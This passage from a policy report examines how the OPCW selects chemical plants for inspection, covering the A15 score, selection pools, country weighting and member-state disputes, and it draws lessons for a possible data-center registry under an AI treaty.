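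Inspectors learn the details of each plant when they arrive. The OPCW's *OCPF PIB Guidelines* recommend that the company's opening briefing cover the types of reaction at each plant, the materials its equipment is made of, whether it runs in batches and whether it is multipurpose. The inspectors then tour the site and look at the relevant plants. If the government agrees to open the records, the inspectors can compare production logs with the declared range and check a complete list of the chemicals on site for any that belong to Schedule 1 or that the company should have declared. In some cases they also ask for waste analyses, which can reveal chemicals that don't appear elsewhere in the records.

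The OPCW therefore learns far more about a plant's potential from a single visit than from years of declarations. But it has to choose which site to visit before it has most of this information, so its selection formula, the A15 score, relies mainly on the declared codes and ranges.

The advisers suggested that governments could add the type of process and the type of plant to the declaration, or that the OPCW could fill the gaps from reliable outside sources. They doubted that members would agree to broad changes in declarations soon. The lesson for designers of a data center registry is to decide which facts would make a site worth visiting and ask for them on the form.

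### What the inspectors found in 2024

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. Of these, 137 were at OCPFs and took up 1,141 of the 2,223 inspector days. The last column of the table shows the number of inspectable sites divided by the number of inspections that year.

| Category | Share of declared sites | Inspections in 2024 | Share of inspectable sites visited | Inspector days | Years to visit every site once at this rate |
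|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 0.5% | 11 | 39% | 229 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 8% | 42 | 18% | 755 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 7% | 10 | 3% | 98 | 37 |
| OCPF | 84% | 137 | 3% | 1,141 | 32 |

The 32-year figure for OCPFs reflects the pace of inspections. It doesn't predict when every site will have been visited, since the OPCW had already visited about 1,400 of them by April 2015 and some inspections are repeat visits. According to Gulay and Forman, repeat visits made up 34 of the 169 OCPF inspections planned for 2015. At that year's pace, covering the 4,278 inspectable sites would have taken about 25 years, so the share of sites inspected each year has fallen since then.

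In 2024, inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the most serious of the OPCW's published categories. When they record one, the Director-General must ask the government for clarification and, if that doesn't resolve it, inform the Executive Council, the smaller body of member states that oversees the OPCW's work. Eleven inspections raised lesser issues that required further attention. In 108 inspections, more than half of the total, the team recommended that the government provide more information in its declarations. Poor declarations also led to the three mistaken visits to OCPFs that weren't inspectable.

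Apart from those three visits, the OPCW's figures combine all four categories, so they don't show how many of the problems arose at OCPFs. But the other categories received only 63 inspections in total, so at least 45 of the 108 recommendations must have followed OCPF visits. The 11 issues could have come from any category.

How many OCPFs turned out to matter therefore depends on what "matter" means. Inspectors found no sites with serious grounds for suspicion in 2024. The number of sites that someone could convert to weapons work is certainly higher, but the advisers gave examples of relevant plants without estimating how many there were. The inspections did find plenty of poor paperwork. Correcting it is far from the purpose the negotiators had in mind, but it is still worthwhile because the OPCW uses the same paperwork to choose which sites to inspect next.

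### Is the category worth the effort?

These figures give critics of the category a fairly strong case. Half of the inspectors' time on industry goes to sites that make no scheduled chemical in declarable amounts or that are due for a visit because of their other products. Some of those sites could not make a weapon without extensive rebuilding. The OPCW's own advisers questioned whether the current frequency of routine inspections did much to show that a country was complying, since each visit examines only a small part of the country's obligations. They thought other ways of gathering information might achieve more than additional visits.

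The OPCW's advisers also identified a gap that more inspections cannot close. Inspectors can check whether a government has described its declared sites correctly, but the Convention's verification rules provide no way to check whether it has declared every site it should. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programs, combines its inspection results with satellite images, trade data and other outside sources to look for undeclared activity. The advisers wanted the OPCW to move in that direction. They also proposed visits to National Authorities to review how these bodies collect data from companies. Countries could volunteer for these reviews and receive fewer site inspections in return.

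The clean results are weak evidence for either side. Inspectors would find nothing if the prospect of a visit deterred governments from misusing declared plants, but also if no government had ever considered misusing them. A government that did misuse a plant would have at least five days' notice to remove the evidence. A clean inspection shows only that inspectors saw no sign that the plant was making a weapon, not that it couldn't make one.

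The odds of an inspection give a better idea of how much deterrence is plausible. If every inspectable OCPF had the same 3% chance each year, a site would have about a 14% chance of at least one inspection in five years and 26% in ten. The actual odds differ between sites because the OPCW weights its selection. A government planning a quick conversion could easily accept that risk, but one planning to use the same commercial plant for a decade might not, especially as exposure would be very damaging. Cheats could build a secret plant instead, but they would lose the cover of a legitimate business and have to pay for a separate facility. The Office of Technology Assessment counted raising the economic and political costs of cheating among the main purposes of verification.

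The category's value as a map is easier to show. All 80 countries with a declared industrial site of any kind have OCPFs, while only 24 have an inspectable Schedule 2 site and 31 an inspectable Schedule 3 site. Without OCPFs, routine inspections would probably reach far fewer countries and fall more heavily on those with scheduled chemicals, which was one of the industry's complaints in 1991. The map is also fairly current, since governments updated the entries for 99.5% of declarable OCPFs in 2024. Any member state can ask the OPCW for the lists.

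In 2025, Britain had nine Schedule 2 declarations and none for Schedule 3, while 66 organisations submitted declarations for organic chemicals. Although that number has fallen by more than half since 1998, without these declarations the OPCW would lack most of what it knows about individual chemical sites in the country.

On balance, the list is easier to defend than the present spread of inspections. Declaring an OCPF costs a company a short form each year, and in exchange other governments learn where large-scale organic chemistry takes place. The eight or so inspector days that a visit takes are a reasonable price for a look at a multipurpose pesticide plant that nobody has visited before, but a poor use of time at a urea plant. The OPCW's advisers reached a similar view. They considered the OCPF regime flexible and not especially burdensome for industry, and they wanted to sort the sites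 more sharply:

| Type of production | Examples | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to convert | Insecticides, herbicides | Higher chance of inspection |
| Less relevant | Oils, perfumes, cosmetics, starches, glues | Check outside sources first, then decide whether to inspect |
| Least relevant | Methanol, urea, formaldehyde, MTBE, some soap, food and drink | No declaration, unless the site starts making something else |
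| Relevant but often too small to declare | Very potent drugs | Reconsider the thresholds |

Because the proposal sorts plants largely by product, which is what governments declare, it could give low priority to a versatile plant that happens to make perfume ingredients. An exemption would also rely on companies to report when they change products. That risk seems small for methanol or urea plants, which are difficult to convert. It would be larger for the middle group, which may be why the advisers wanted a desk check for those sites instead of an exemption.

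The Director-General agreed with the report in August 2015 but could not carry out all of it. In the OPCW's *The Impact of Developments in Science and Technology* (2015), he left the exemptions and the revision of thresholds for member states to decide. Nine years later, governments were still discussing very potent drugs in their consultations on industry inspections, and the number of declared OCPFs had grown by 200.

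## How does the OPCW choose which of these plants to inspect?

The OPCW chooses OCPFs by weighted lottery. The Verification Annex requires random selection and lists three factors that should affect the odds: a fair geographical spread, the information the OPCW holds about each site, and proposals from member states. Since 2008 the OPCW has used only the first two. Governments have not agreed on the third, so the OPCW still calls its method an interim measure.

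The two factors in use, a fair spread across countries and information about the sites, conflict. To spread inspections fairly, the OPCW has to visit many countries, including some with only a handful of unremarkable plants. If it went by the information about sites, it would inspect the plants that look easiest to convert, which are probably concentrated in the few countries with very large chemical industries. Each change of method since 2000 has shifted the balance between the two factors.

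### From a lottery of countries to a lottery of sites

According to Gulay and Forman, the OPCW's first method was to draw a country, giving each the same chance, and then draw a plant site within it. This spread visits widely, but a plant's odds depended mostly on how many other plants its country had. On average, a country's only plant was 900 times as likely to be chosen as a plant in a country with 900. A relevance score could shift the odds between plants in the same country, but it couldn't direct inspectors toward countries with more worrying plants.

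Under this method, inspectors visited only 521 of more than 4,560 inspectable sites between April 2000 and December 2007, according to Sengupta (2018).

In 2008 the OPCW replaced the two steps with a single draw from the worldwide list. A site's odds of being picked depended on how many sites its country had, how relevant they were, and how relevant the site itself was. After a year, the Director-General reported that the results matched the projections he had published in 2007 (OPCW, 2009). The OPCW still uses this draw, but since 2012 it has first sorted the sites into pools, using a revised relevance score.

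### The A15 score

The revised score is called A15. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) defines it as follows:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make discrete organic chemicals | The number of plants |
| M | The site's yearly output of these chemicals | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
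| G | Main products | 1, 3 or 7, depending on the product code |
| P | PSF chemicals | 7 if the site has at least one PSF plant, otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years, otherwise the number of years since the last one, divided by 10 |

The product codes behind G come from the United Nations' standard classification of traded goods. Pesticides and medicines score 7, plastics score 3, and alcohols, fertilizers, soaps and perfumes score 1. The OPCW changed only this factor when it replaced the previous score, A14, which dated from 2000. It re-sorted the codes to fit what inspectors had found at such plants, which required no new data from governments.

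M is the oddest factor because very high tonnage lowers a site's priority, even though high tonnage puts the site on the list. M rises from 1 to 3 at 1,000 tonnes and falls back to 1 at 10,000, so a site that expands from 9,000 to 11,000 tonnes loses two-thirds of its score. The OPCW doesn't explain the drop, but a likely reason is that the largest plants are often the hardest to convert.

Two examples show how far apart scores can be. Suppose that inspectors have visited neither site. The first has one plant that makes 5,000 tonnes a year, with no PSF chemicals and products in the lowest group:

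1^1.5 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3

The second has four plants with a combined output in the same range. At least one makes a PSF chemical, and the main products are in the highest group:

4^1.5 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 8 × 3 × 49 = 1,176

The second site's score is 392 times the first's. A year after an inspection, the second site's score would fall to about 118 because A would be 0.1.

The score also separates some sites that look alike in tonnage. The urea and pesticide producers compared earlier both declare more than 10,000 tonnes. If each site has a single plant and the pesticides contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the urea producer scores 1 and the pesticide producer scores 49.

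But the score depends on the quality of the declarations. These don't record whether a plant works in batches, so the formula uses N, the number of plants at a site, as a rough proxy for flexibility, assuming that a site with many plants can make many things. Governments report this number only approximately, and N is the only factor with an exponent above 1, so counting three plants instead of four would lower a site's score by 35%.

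### Sorting sites into pools

Each year the OPCW takes the OCPFs in each country that inspectors have not yet visited, ranks them by A15 score and divides the ranking into thirds. The top thirds from all countries form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Sites already visited go into pool D.

The OPCW sets aside part of the year's inspections for repeat visits to sites drawn from pool D. The rest are first visits, with 85% going to sites from pool A, 10% to sites from pool B and 5% to sites from pool C. In 2015 it planned 135 first visits, which works out to about 115 from pool A, 13 from pool B and 7 from pool C. Since the three pools are roughly the same size, a site in pool A is on average 17 times as likely to be visited as a site in pool C. The visits to pools B and C maintain some deterrence at low-scoring plants because their owners can't rule out an inspection.

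The share of repeat visits was 5% from 2005 to 2011 and had reached 20% by 2015. Pool D also includes some sites that inspectors have visited only because of their scheduled chemicals. The OPCW treats these sites as already visited, which lowers their chance of another inspection. It still applied this rule in 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

The OPCW ranks sites separately within each country, so pool A contains the top third of each country's sites rather than the most relevant sites in the world. Even a country that makes only soap and fertilizer has sites in pool A. In the draw for 2022, 14% of the sites in pool A scored below 10, which the OPCW classes as low relevance.

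### The draw within each pool

The OPCW then draws sites from each pool with the formula it has used since 2008. The calculation has four steps:

1. Each country gets a geographical weight of 1 + ½√n, where n is the number of its sites in the pool. Four sites give a weight of 2, and 900 sites give a weight of 16.
2. Each country also gets a technical weight of 1 + ½√S, where S is the sum of its sites' A15 scores in the pool.
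3. Dividing each weight by the total for all countries gives a geographical share and a technical share. The average of the two is the country's chance in each draw.
4. Within the country, the geographical half of this chance is split equally between the sites, and the technical half is split in proportion to their scores.

The square root is a compromise between treating countries equally and treating sites equally. A country with 900 sites has 225 times as many as a country with four, but only eight times the geographical weight. Each site in the smaller country therefore carries about 28 times as much geographical weight as each site in the larger one. Under the original two-step method, it would have carried 225 times as much.

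This can outweigh even a large difference in relevance. Suppose that a pool contains sites from only two countries:

| | Small country | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in the pool | 4, each scoring 5 | 100, each scoring 100 |
| Geographical weight | 2 | 6 |
| Geographical share | 25% | 75% |
| Technical weight | 3.2 | 51 |
| Technical share | 6% | 94% |
| Country's chance in each draw | 15.5% | 84.5% |
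| Each site's chance in each draw | 3.9% | 0.8% |

A site in the small country has a twentieth of the score but more than four times the chance of an inspection. A higher score always raises a site's chance within a single country, but the number of other sites in the pool can matter more between countries.

Before the official draw, OPCW staff check the declarations, run several simulations and correct any errors they find. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program that selects the sites. Late declarations may keep new sites out of the draw, and inaccurate ones can lead to the selection of irrelevant sites.

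### What the yearly cap changes

The lottery can assign a country more inspections than the treaty's yearly cap allows. The cap is 20 for any country with 340 or more sites. When a country reaches its cap, the OPCW gives the surplus inspections to the next sites drawn in other countries. No site can receive more than two inspections a year.

OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) shows this effect in the draw for 2022. The correlation between the number of inspectable sites in a country and the number the program selected was 0.98. It fell to 0.89 after the OPCW applied the cap and moved the surplus visits elsewhere.

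The cap and the square root both move inspections away from the countries with the most sites. The result by region was as follows:

| Regional group | Share of inspectable sites | Share of planned OCPF inspections, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 59% | 51% |
| Western Europe and Others (includes the United States) | 31% | 32% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5% | 8% |
| Eastern Europe | 4% | 8% |
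| Africa | 1% | 1% |

The method has no rule for balancing regions, so these shares result entirely from how it treats individual countries. Asia received fewer inspections than its share of sites would suggest, and Eastern Europe received twice as many as its share would suggest. The two largest groups still received 83% of the planned inspections, a little less than their 90% share of the sites.

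### The 2019 changes

To spread inspections geographically, the Executive Council set a target in October 2011 that at least 50%, and preferably 60%, of the countries with inspectable industrial sites should receive at least one industry inspection of any type each year. By 2019 the OPCW was only just meeting the 50% minimum. The number of countries that received OCPF inspections had been falling since 2016, and some governments had complained that inspectors were returning to the same plants too often.

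The OPCW adjusted the method that year, making the draw less likely to pick a recently inspected site again. The average gap between visits to the same site was much longer from 2020 onward. The number of countries selected for OCPF inspections also rose, from 37 in 2019 to 46 in the plan for 2020, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2021).

The wider spread didn't last, and the OPCW had warned that it probably wouldn't. The table combines figures from four of the OPCW's annual evaluations. It follows the OPCW in counting a score of 100 or more as high and a score below 10 as low.

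| Year | Countries selected for OCPF inspections | Countries selected for any industry inspection | High-scoring share of inspectable sites | High-scoring share of OCPF inspections | Low-scoring share of OCPF inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 37 | 52% | 16% | 31% | 30% |
| 2020 | 46 | 61% | 22% | 33% | 41% |
| 2021 | 40 | 56% | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| 2022 | 41 | 53% | 22% | 40% | 32% |

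The figures for 2020 to 2022 are for planned inspections. During the pandemic, inspectors carried out only 55 of the 169 OCPF inspections planned for 2020 and 38 of the 162 planned for 2021, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022). The OPCW had a budget for only 110 inspections in 2022, but it based its evaluation on a full selection of 162 sites.

The widest spread of countries and the weakest targeting both came in 2020. The share of low-scoring sites rose from 30% to 41% that year, and high-scoring sites were only one and a half times as common among planned inspections as on the list. Four years of data can't prove that one caused the other, but we would expect a trade-off from the formula, because reaching more countries means more visits to places with few sites to choose from. An inspection scheme for data centers would face the same choice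 if it had to visit many countries while the most capable sites were in only a few.

### How well does the targeting work?

In the plan for 2022, high-scoring sites made up 22% of inspectable OCPFs and 40% of inspections. Low-scoring sites made up half of inspectable OCPFs and about a third of inspections. A high-scoring site was therefore almost three times as likely to be inspected as a low-scoring one.

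If these proportions are applied to the 137 OCPF inspections in 2024, a high-scoring site had roughly a 5.6% chance of a visit that year, and a low-scoring site roughly 2%. If those odds stayed constant, the chance of at least one visit in ten years would be about 44% for the high-scoring site and 18% for the low-scoring one.

Nearly all of this targeting comes from the pools. The median score in the 2022 draw was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, so drawing most first visits from pool A automatically favors relevant sites. An unvisited site cannot score below 1, so the formula gives at least half of pool C the same minimum score.

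Within a pool, the OPCW found that the score had "little to no impact" on which sites came up. Its figures for pool A in 2022 are more awkward than that:

| A15 score | Share of pool A sites | Share of pool A inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to 99 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 37% | 42% |

High-scoring sites were selected slightly more often than they would have been in an unweighted draw, low-scoring sites much more often, and mid-scoring sites less often. The country weights are the most likely explanation. Many of the low-scoring sites in pool A are probably in countries with few unvisited plants, where each site gets a large part of its country's weight, as in the two-country example above.

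The OPCW has become less critical of this over time. Its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020) concluded that the method had only "partially" achieved its goals and recommended adjusting the calculation to give the most relevant sites in each pool better odds of selection. The OPCW repeated this advice in 2021. The evaluations published in 2022 and 2023 omit the recommendation and conclude that the method achieves its goals, although they report the same weakness within the pools.

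In 2011 the OPCW expected 54% of inspections to take place at high-scoring sites and 16% at low-scoring ones. It later ran new simulations with declarations from 2017, which lowered the expected share for high-scoring sites to 40%. The plan for 2022 matched the revised figure but fell short of the original, and its share for low-scoring sites was twice the original forecast.

Part of the shortfall may arise because inspectors visit the high-scoring sites first, which the OPCW pointed out leaves fewer of them unvisited each year. Visited sites also score lower for a decade because of the A factor, so some no longer count as high-scoring even though their plants haven't changed. A falling share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the draw has become worse at selecting relevant plants.

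The 2023 evaluation also contradicts itself. Paragraph 17 states that the method selected relatively more low-scoring sites and fewer high-scoring ones, while the conclusions state the opposite. The figures support the conclusions if the comparison is with the full list, where low-scoring sites are much more common than among the inspections. Paragraph 17 makes more sense as a comparison with the revised forecast, because low-scoring sites took 32% of inspections and were forecast to take 27%. But the share of high-scoring sites was exactly as forecast, so at most the claim about low-scoring sites is right. The same wording appears in the evaluation for 2019, when high-scoring sites did fall short of the forecast, and the OPCW may have reused it.

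The conclusions also overstate the result for medium-scoring sites. These sites made up 28% of both the list and the planned inspections, so the method didn't favor them.

Governments discussed how well OCPF selection was working again in 2024, but the OPCW doesn't break down that year's inspections by score in its account of industry verification.

### Most countries are running out of unvisited sites

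The method gives priority to plants that inspectors have never visited, but by the draw for 2022, three-quarters of the countries with inspectable sites had none or almost none of these left. The OPCW expected another 15 countries to reach that point within a few years, and four or five to still have many.

The backlog of unvisited sites has been growing in the country that has the most of them. The sizes of its selection pools imply that it had about 940 in the draw for 2019 and about 1,050 in the draw for 2022. The pandemic, which stopped most inspections, is probably part of the reason for the increase. At the maximum of 20 inspections a year, clearing the backlog would take more than 50 years, even if none of them were repeat visits or Schedule 3 inspections.

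First visits will therefore increasingly have to take place in a few countries where the cap limits inspections. Five countries could receive at most 100 inspections a year between them, and fewer if some of them had under 340 sites. At the 2024 level of 137 OCPF inspections, at least 37 would have to take place in other countries, mostly as repeat visits. The OPCW could increase the share drawn from pool D, which would help it meet the target for geographical spread. But inspectors would then visit plants in small countries for a second or third time while hundreds of plants in the countries with the largest chemical industries remained uninspected.

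## Why have governments not agreed on a permanent way of choosing?

The OPCW's lottery leaves out proposals by States Parties, the third factor in Part IX, paragraph 11 of the treaty's Verification Annex. The OPCW could turn the other two factors into a formula on its own, but under paragraph 25 the Conference of the States Parties had to decide on what basis governments would make proposals. The only basis the treaty suggests is a regional one.

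The Conference was supposed to decide on a permanent way of choosing in the treaty's third year, but it still has not. The Convention lets it decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, but members have not resolved this question that way.

### What a proposal could do to the odds

The OPCW's 2011 note on the selection method doesn't explain why governments failed to agree on proposals, but some arithmetic shows why they are sensitive. In the two-country example in the previous section, each of the small country's four sites had a 3.9% chance in each draw. That is the average of its geographical share (6.25%) and its technical share (1.5%). Suppose that members added proposals as a third share with equal weight, and that half of all proposals named one of those four sites. Its chance in each draw would become:

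(6.25% + 1.5% + 50%) ÷ 3 ≈ 19%

That is about five times its original chance. If the same proposals named only the country, and the formula split them equally among the country's sites, each site's chance would rise to about 7%. Proposals that named a region would barely affect any single plant's chance. How specific the proposals were would therefore determine whether governments were expressing a mild preference or more or less choosing the sites.

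There is a reasonable case for letting governments nominate plants for inspection. A government may know things that no declaration contains, for example that a pesticide plant has been buying equipment it has no obvious use for. It could demand a challenge inspection of that plant, but doing so amounts to a public accusation, and no State Party has ever demanded one. Nominating the plant would be a quieter way to get inspectors in.

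The main objection to quiet nominations is that a government could nominate a plant without giving any evidence, perhaps to harass a rival or to burden a competitor of its own companies. A large bloc could also coordinate its nominations against one country. Supporters could reply that a nomination would only raise a plant's chance of being drawn in a lottery, that no site can receive more than two inspections a year, and that only the OPCW's inspectors, not the nominating government, would see the plant.

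These safeguards would limit the harm but do little to build trust. If the OPCW kept nominations secret, a government whose plants were selected repeatedly couldn't tell chance from deliberate targeting. If it published them, each nomination would amount to a mild accusation, and the advantage over challenge inspections would shrink. The objection seems strong against proposals that name sites. Regional proposals largely avoid it, but they would add little to the geographical factor already in the formula.

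### One phrase with two meanings

Governments have found it easier to agree that inspections should go to relevant plants. In April 2008 the Second Review Conference, a special session of members to review how the Convention was working, said it was desirable to direct OCPF inspections towards facilities more relevant to the treaty's purpose. The Executive Council endorsed the same idea for industry verification in February and April 2010.

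This is hard to oppose, partly because it has two meanings. It could mean choosing the OCPFs that would be easiest to convert to weapons production, or visiting fewer OCPFs because almost all of them are less relevant than sites that handle scheduled chemicals.

The disagreement became public at the members' annual conference in late 2010, during talks on the 2011 budget. The journalist Horner interviewed delegates afterwards for *CWC Members Debate Inspection Distribution*. The OPCW had funded 125 OCPF inspections in 2010. Western countries wanted 128 for 2011, but China, India and others objected.

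Speaking for China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, Cuba repeated the Review Conference's wording and called for a "hierarchy of risk". Jorge Lomónaco, Mexico's ambassador to the OPCW, explained that this would lead to more inspections of Schedule 1, 2 and 3 sites and fewer of OCPFs. OPCW members compromised on 127 OCPF inspections and cut Schedule 3 inspections by one, to 29.

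Governments were not arguing about money. Lomónaco put the cost of an OCPF inspection at about $10,000, so the three extra visits would have cost about $30,000 in a budget of roughly $100 million. He said the debate had been going on for about ten years and urged members to agree on a definitive selection method as soon as possible. Another participant told Horner that the positions did not split simply between developed and developing countries and had changed over time.

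### Would a hierarchy of risk use inspectors better?

The intuitive argument for the hierarchy is that a Schedule 2 site may be handling a weapons precursor today, while the owner of an OCPF would first have to convert the plant, and in some cases rebuild it.

But the OPCW already inspects the higher-risk categories much more often, so the dispute is about how large that difference should be. If it had inspected 68 OCPFs in 2024 instead of 137, it would have had time for roughly 32 more Schedule 2 inspections, which each take more than twice as long.

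| | Actual 2024 inspections | Half as many OCPF inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 inspections | 42 | 74 |
| Years to visit every inspectable Schedule 2 site | 5.5 | 3 |
| OCPF inspections | 137 | 68 |
| Years to visit every inspectable OCPF | 32 | 65 |
| Average OCPF's chance of a visit within ten years | 26% | 14% |

The gain at Schedule 2 sites looks modest, since a government that wanted to hide weapons production would already have good reason to avoid a site that inspectors visit every five or six years. The loss at OCPFs is more serious because deterrence there is already weak.

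A steeper hierarchy would also take inspections away from the 25 or more countries where OCPFs are nearly all there is to inspect.

The critics are right that inspecting urea plants and other sites that would be hard to convert to weapons production is a poor use of time. But the OPCW could deal with this by choosing better which OCPFs to inspect, without shifting inspections to facilities that handle scheduled chemicals.

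### Do more OCPF inspections single out newer industries?

Some developing countries had long worried about their young chemical industries, and this worry became more specific as the OCPF category grew. By 2010, according to Horner, China and India together had more than 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 OCPFs, and many of the rest were in other developing countries. Shifting inspections from scheduled-chemical facilities to OCPFs was therefore likely to shift them towards newer industries.

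The treaty's yearly cap on inspections addresses much of this for China and India. Each could receive at most 20 OCPF and Schedule 3 inspections combined per year, so together they could account for no more than 40 of the 127 OCPF inspections planned for 2011, or 31%, even though they had at least 40% of the sites. An OCPF in China or India had at most a 2% chance of being inspected that year, compared with about 2.9% or more elsewhere.

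The complaint is stronger for countries with medium-sized industries. Once the largest countries reach the cap, any further inspections must go to other countries, including developing countries with a few dozen plants. Those governments could reasonably object to their plants getting more attention because China had reached its cap. But this objection concerns the cap and the geographical weights, and it would apply to any method that kept them.

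### Why not ask companies for more detail?

If the OPCW knew which OCPFs were flexible batch plants, it could find the relevant ones without nominations from governments. The objections to collecting this information are the paperwork for thousands of sites, the risk to trade secrets, and the treaty's rule that the OPCW collect only the minimum information it needs.

None of these objections seems strong enough to rule out adding one or two boxes to the declaration form, since a plant manager knows whether the plant runs in batches and whether it makes more than one product.

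A more serious difficulty is that new information would shift inspections from some countries to others. Half of a country's weight in each draw depends on the relevance scores of its sites. If "multipurpose" raised a site's score, countries with many batch plants would receive more visits, and a government that expected more visits would have a reason to oppose the box even if it took little time to fill in. Careful reporting could also attract more inspections than vague reporting.

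The OPCW could avoid most of this problem by using the new information only to compare sites within the same country. That would improve its choice of plants to inspect without changing how many inspections each country could expect. An AI treaty could have the same problem if governments declared their data centers before negotiating the details of the form, because each would then know roughly how much an extra question would disadvantage it.

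### How the temporary method survived

Members had discussed site selection for years in the Industry Cluster, the informal consultations on chemical industry issues. When they had still not agreed by 2007, the Director-General introduced a method on his own initiative. In September of that year he told the Executive Council that it would apply until members agreed on a permanent one, and the OPCW began using it in 2008.

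In 2010 the Council appointed two ambassadors, Fauziah Mohamad Taib of Malaysia and Pieter de Savornin Lohman of the Netherlands, to lead a new round of talks. In their June 2011 report, they recommended that the Director-General improve the interim method with the three selection pools and an updated relevance score, without asking governments for more information. They did not propose a permanent method.

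The Council "noted" their report in July, which is weaker than adopting it. The Director-General announced the changes in September, and they took effect in January 2012. The Council also asked for yearly reports on how well the revised method performed.

The recommendations avoided nearly everything that governments had disputed. They kept proposals by States Parties out of the formula and did not change declarations. The OPCW also expected each country to receive about as many inspections as before. This probably explains why the method ranks sites only against others in the same country, which looks technically odd. A worldwide ranking would have selected more of the most relevant plants, but it would also have moved inspections from some countries to others.

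In October 2011 the Council considered the number of inspections. Its guidelines included the 50% minimum for geographical spread. Members had argued in 2010 over adding three visits to OCPFs, but by early 2012 they had also agreed to raise the total to 241 inspections a year, which added 32 OCPF visits.

The result looks like a trade in which governments that wanted more OCPF inspections got them, and their critics got better targeting and a commitment to geographical spread. This also made a permanent method less urgent, since both sides could accept the interim one. Replacing it would have meant reopening the question of proposals.

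Later discussions were mostly about how the method worked in practice. The OPCW's *Matrix of Actionable Items Identified at the Third Review Conference* (2013) lists a request from the conference that the OPCW keep demonstrating its random selection to members to increase transparency and confidence. Nine years later, the OPCW's *Updated Matrix of Actionable Items Identified at the Third Review Conference* (2022) still listed this as continuing work. Some governments evidently wanted to see for themselves that the selection was fair, even though the OPCW had published the formula.

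The OPCW's 2019 change to reduce repeat visits and its later evaluations also left the method's interim status as it was.

### The dispute over totals since 2025

The OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2025, and 130 of them were at OCPFs, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The table compares the 2025 inspections with those in 2024 and those planned for 2011.

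| Year | Schedules 1 and 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPFs | Total | OCPF share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 (planned) | 53 | 29 | 127 | 209 | 61% |
| 2024 | 53 | 10 | 137 | 200 | 69% |
| 2025 | 60 | 10 | 130 | 200 | 65% |

Between 2011 and 2024, the allocation of inspections moved away from the hierarchy that Cuba had called for. OCPFs gained ten inspections and Schedule 3 sites lost 19, although Schedule 3 includes phosgene. In 2025 the allocation moved back slightly towards it, with seven more inspections at Schedule 2 sites and seven fewer at OCPFs. The Director-General gave no reason for the change. At the average inspection lengths for 2024, this shift would have added almost 70 inspector days.

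The 2025 inspections took place in 39 countries, about half of those with declared industrial sites, so the OPCW was again close to the minimum in its geographical target. More inspections may not add many countries. The OPCW had completed 154 inspections in 37 countries by early October, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), and the remaining 46 inspections added only two countries.

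In November 2025, OPCW members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). India had wanted 241 in both years. In *Agenda 10(e)*, its October statement to the Executive Council, India regretted the lower figure for 2026 and argued that the OPCW could carry out 241 inspections without increasing its budget in cash terms. At the Conference the following month, India said in *Agenda Item 13* (2025) that 241 was a return to the pre-pandemic level, not an increase, and proposed using money left over from 2024 if funds ran short.

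Britain also wants 241. The UK Government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed the planned return to that number in 2027. Ambassador Rampling's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* repeated the UK's support for it in March 2026.

In 2010 India had opposed three additional OCPF inspections, and it now wanted 31 more industry inspections than were planned for 2026. It may not have changed its mind, because its recent statements are only about the total, not how to divide it. Raising the total from 200 in 2025 to 241 would add 41 inspections. If all of them went to OCPFs, the OPCW could visit every inspectable site once in about 26 years, compared with 34 at the 2025 rate. If they all went to Schedule 2 sites, it could visit those every two and a half years, about as often as Schedule 1 facilities, but the extra visits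 would take more than twice as many inspector days. India and Britain could agree on 241 and still disagree about where the inspectors should go.

India's claim about the budget is plausible. Under the November decision, funding for verification rises by only 3% between 2026 and 2027, from €33.2 million to €34.2 million, while the number of industry inspections rises by 15%. The OPCW's total budget falls slightly, from €82.9 million to €82.0 million. But the 2027 figures were preliminary, and members planned to reassess the organisation's finances during 2026. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists a decision on a draft 2027 budget that the Executive Council issued on October 7, 2026.

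Money may not be the main obstacle. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that the OPCW might not be able to carry out the full plan for the year, citing worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions on its operations in several countries. The OPCW was on schedule at that point, having completed 45 of the year's 210 planned inspections (21%) with less than a fifth of the year gone. As of early December, the final count for 2026 is not yet available. The OPCW announced the 2025 total in March 2026.

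In a March statement, the Director-General gave inspection totals for 2026 and 2027 but did not divide them between the schedules and OCPFs or mention any plan to redistribute inspections. Morocco's ambassador, Mohamed Basri, reported on the industry consultations at the same session, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). The report records no decision on site selection in its account of the Council's verification business.

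Sabrina Dallafior has since become Director-General of the OPCW. Her predecessors initiated the current method, so she could presumably revise it again without waiting for governments to agree on a permanent one.

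## Which AI laws and proposals already set compute thresholds?

Most AI laws with a compute threshold apply it to models, not to data centers. A company in California or the European Union takes on legal duties once it trains a model with more than a set number of operations, wherever the chips are. Some governments collect reports from data centers, but they base the thresholds on electrical power and use the reports to track energy use or protect infrastructure. The closest thing to a compute registry was in the United States, and its legal basis lasted less than 15 months.

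### The American attempt at a registry

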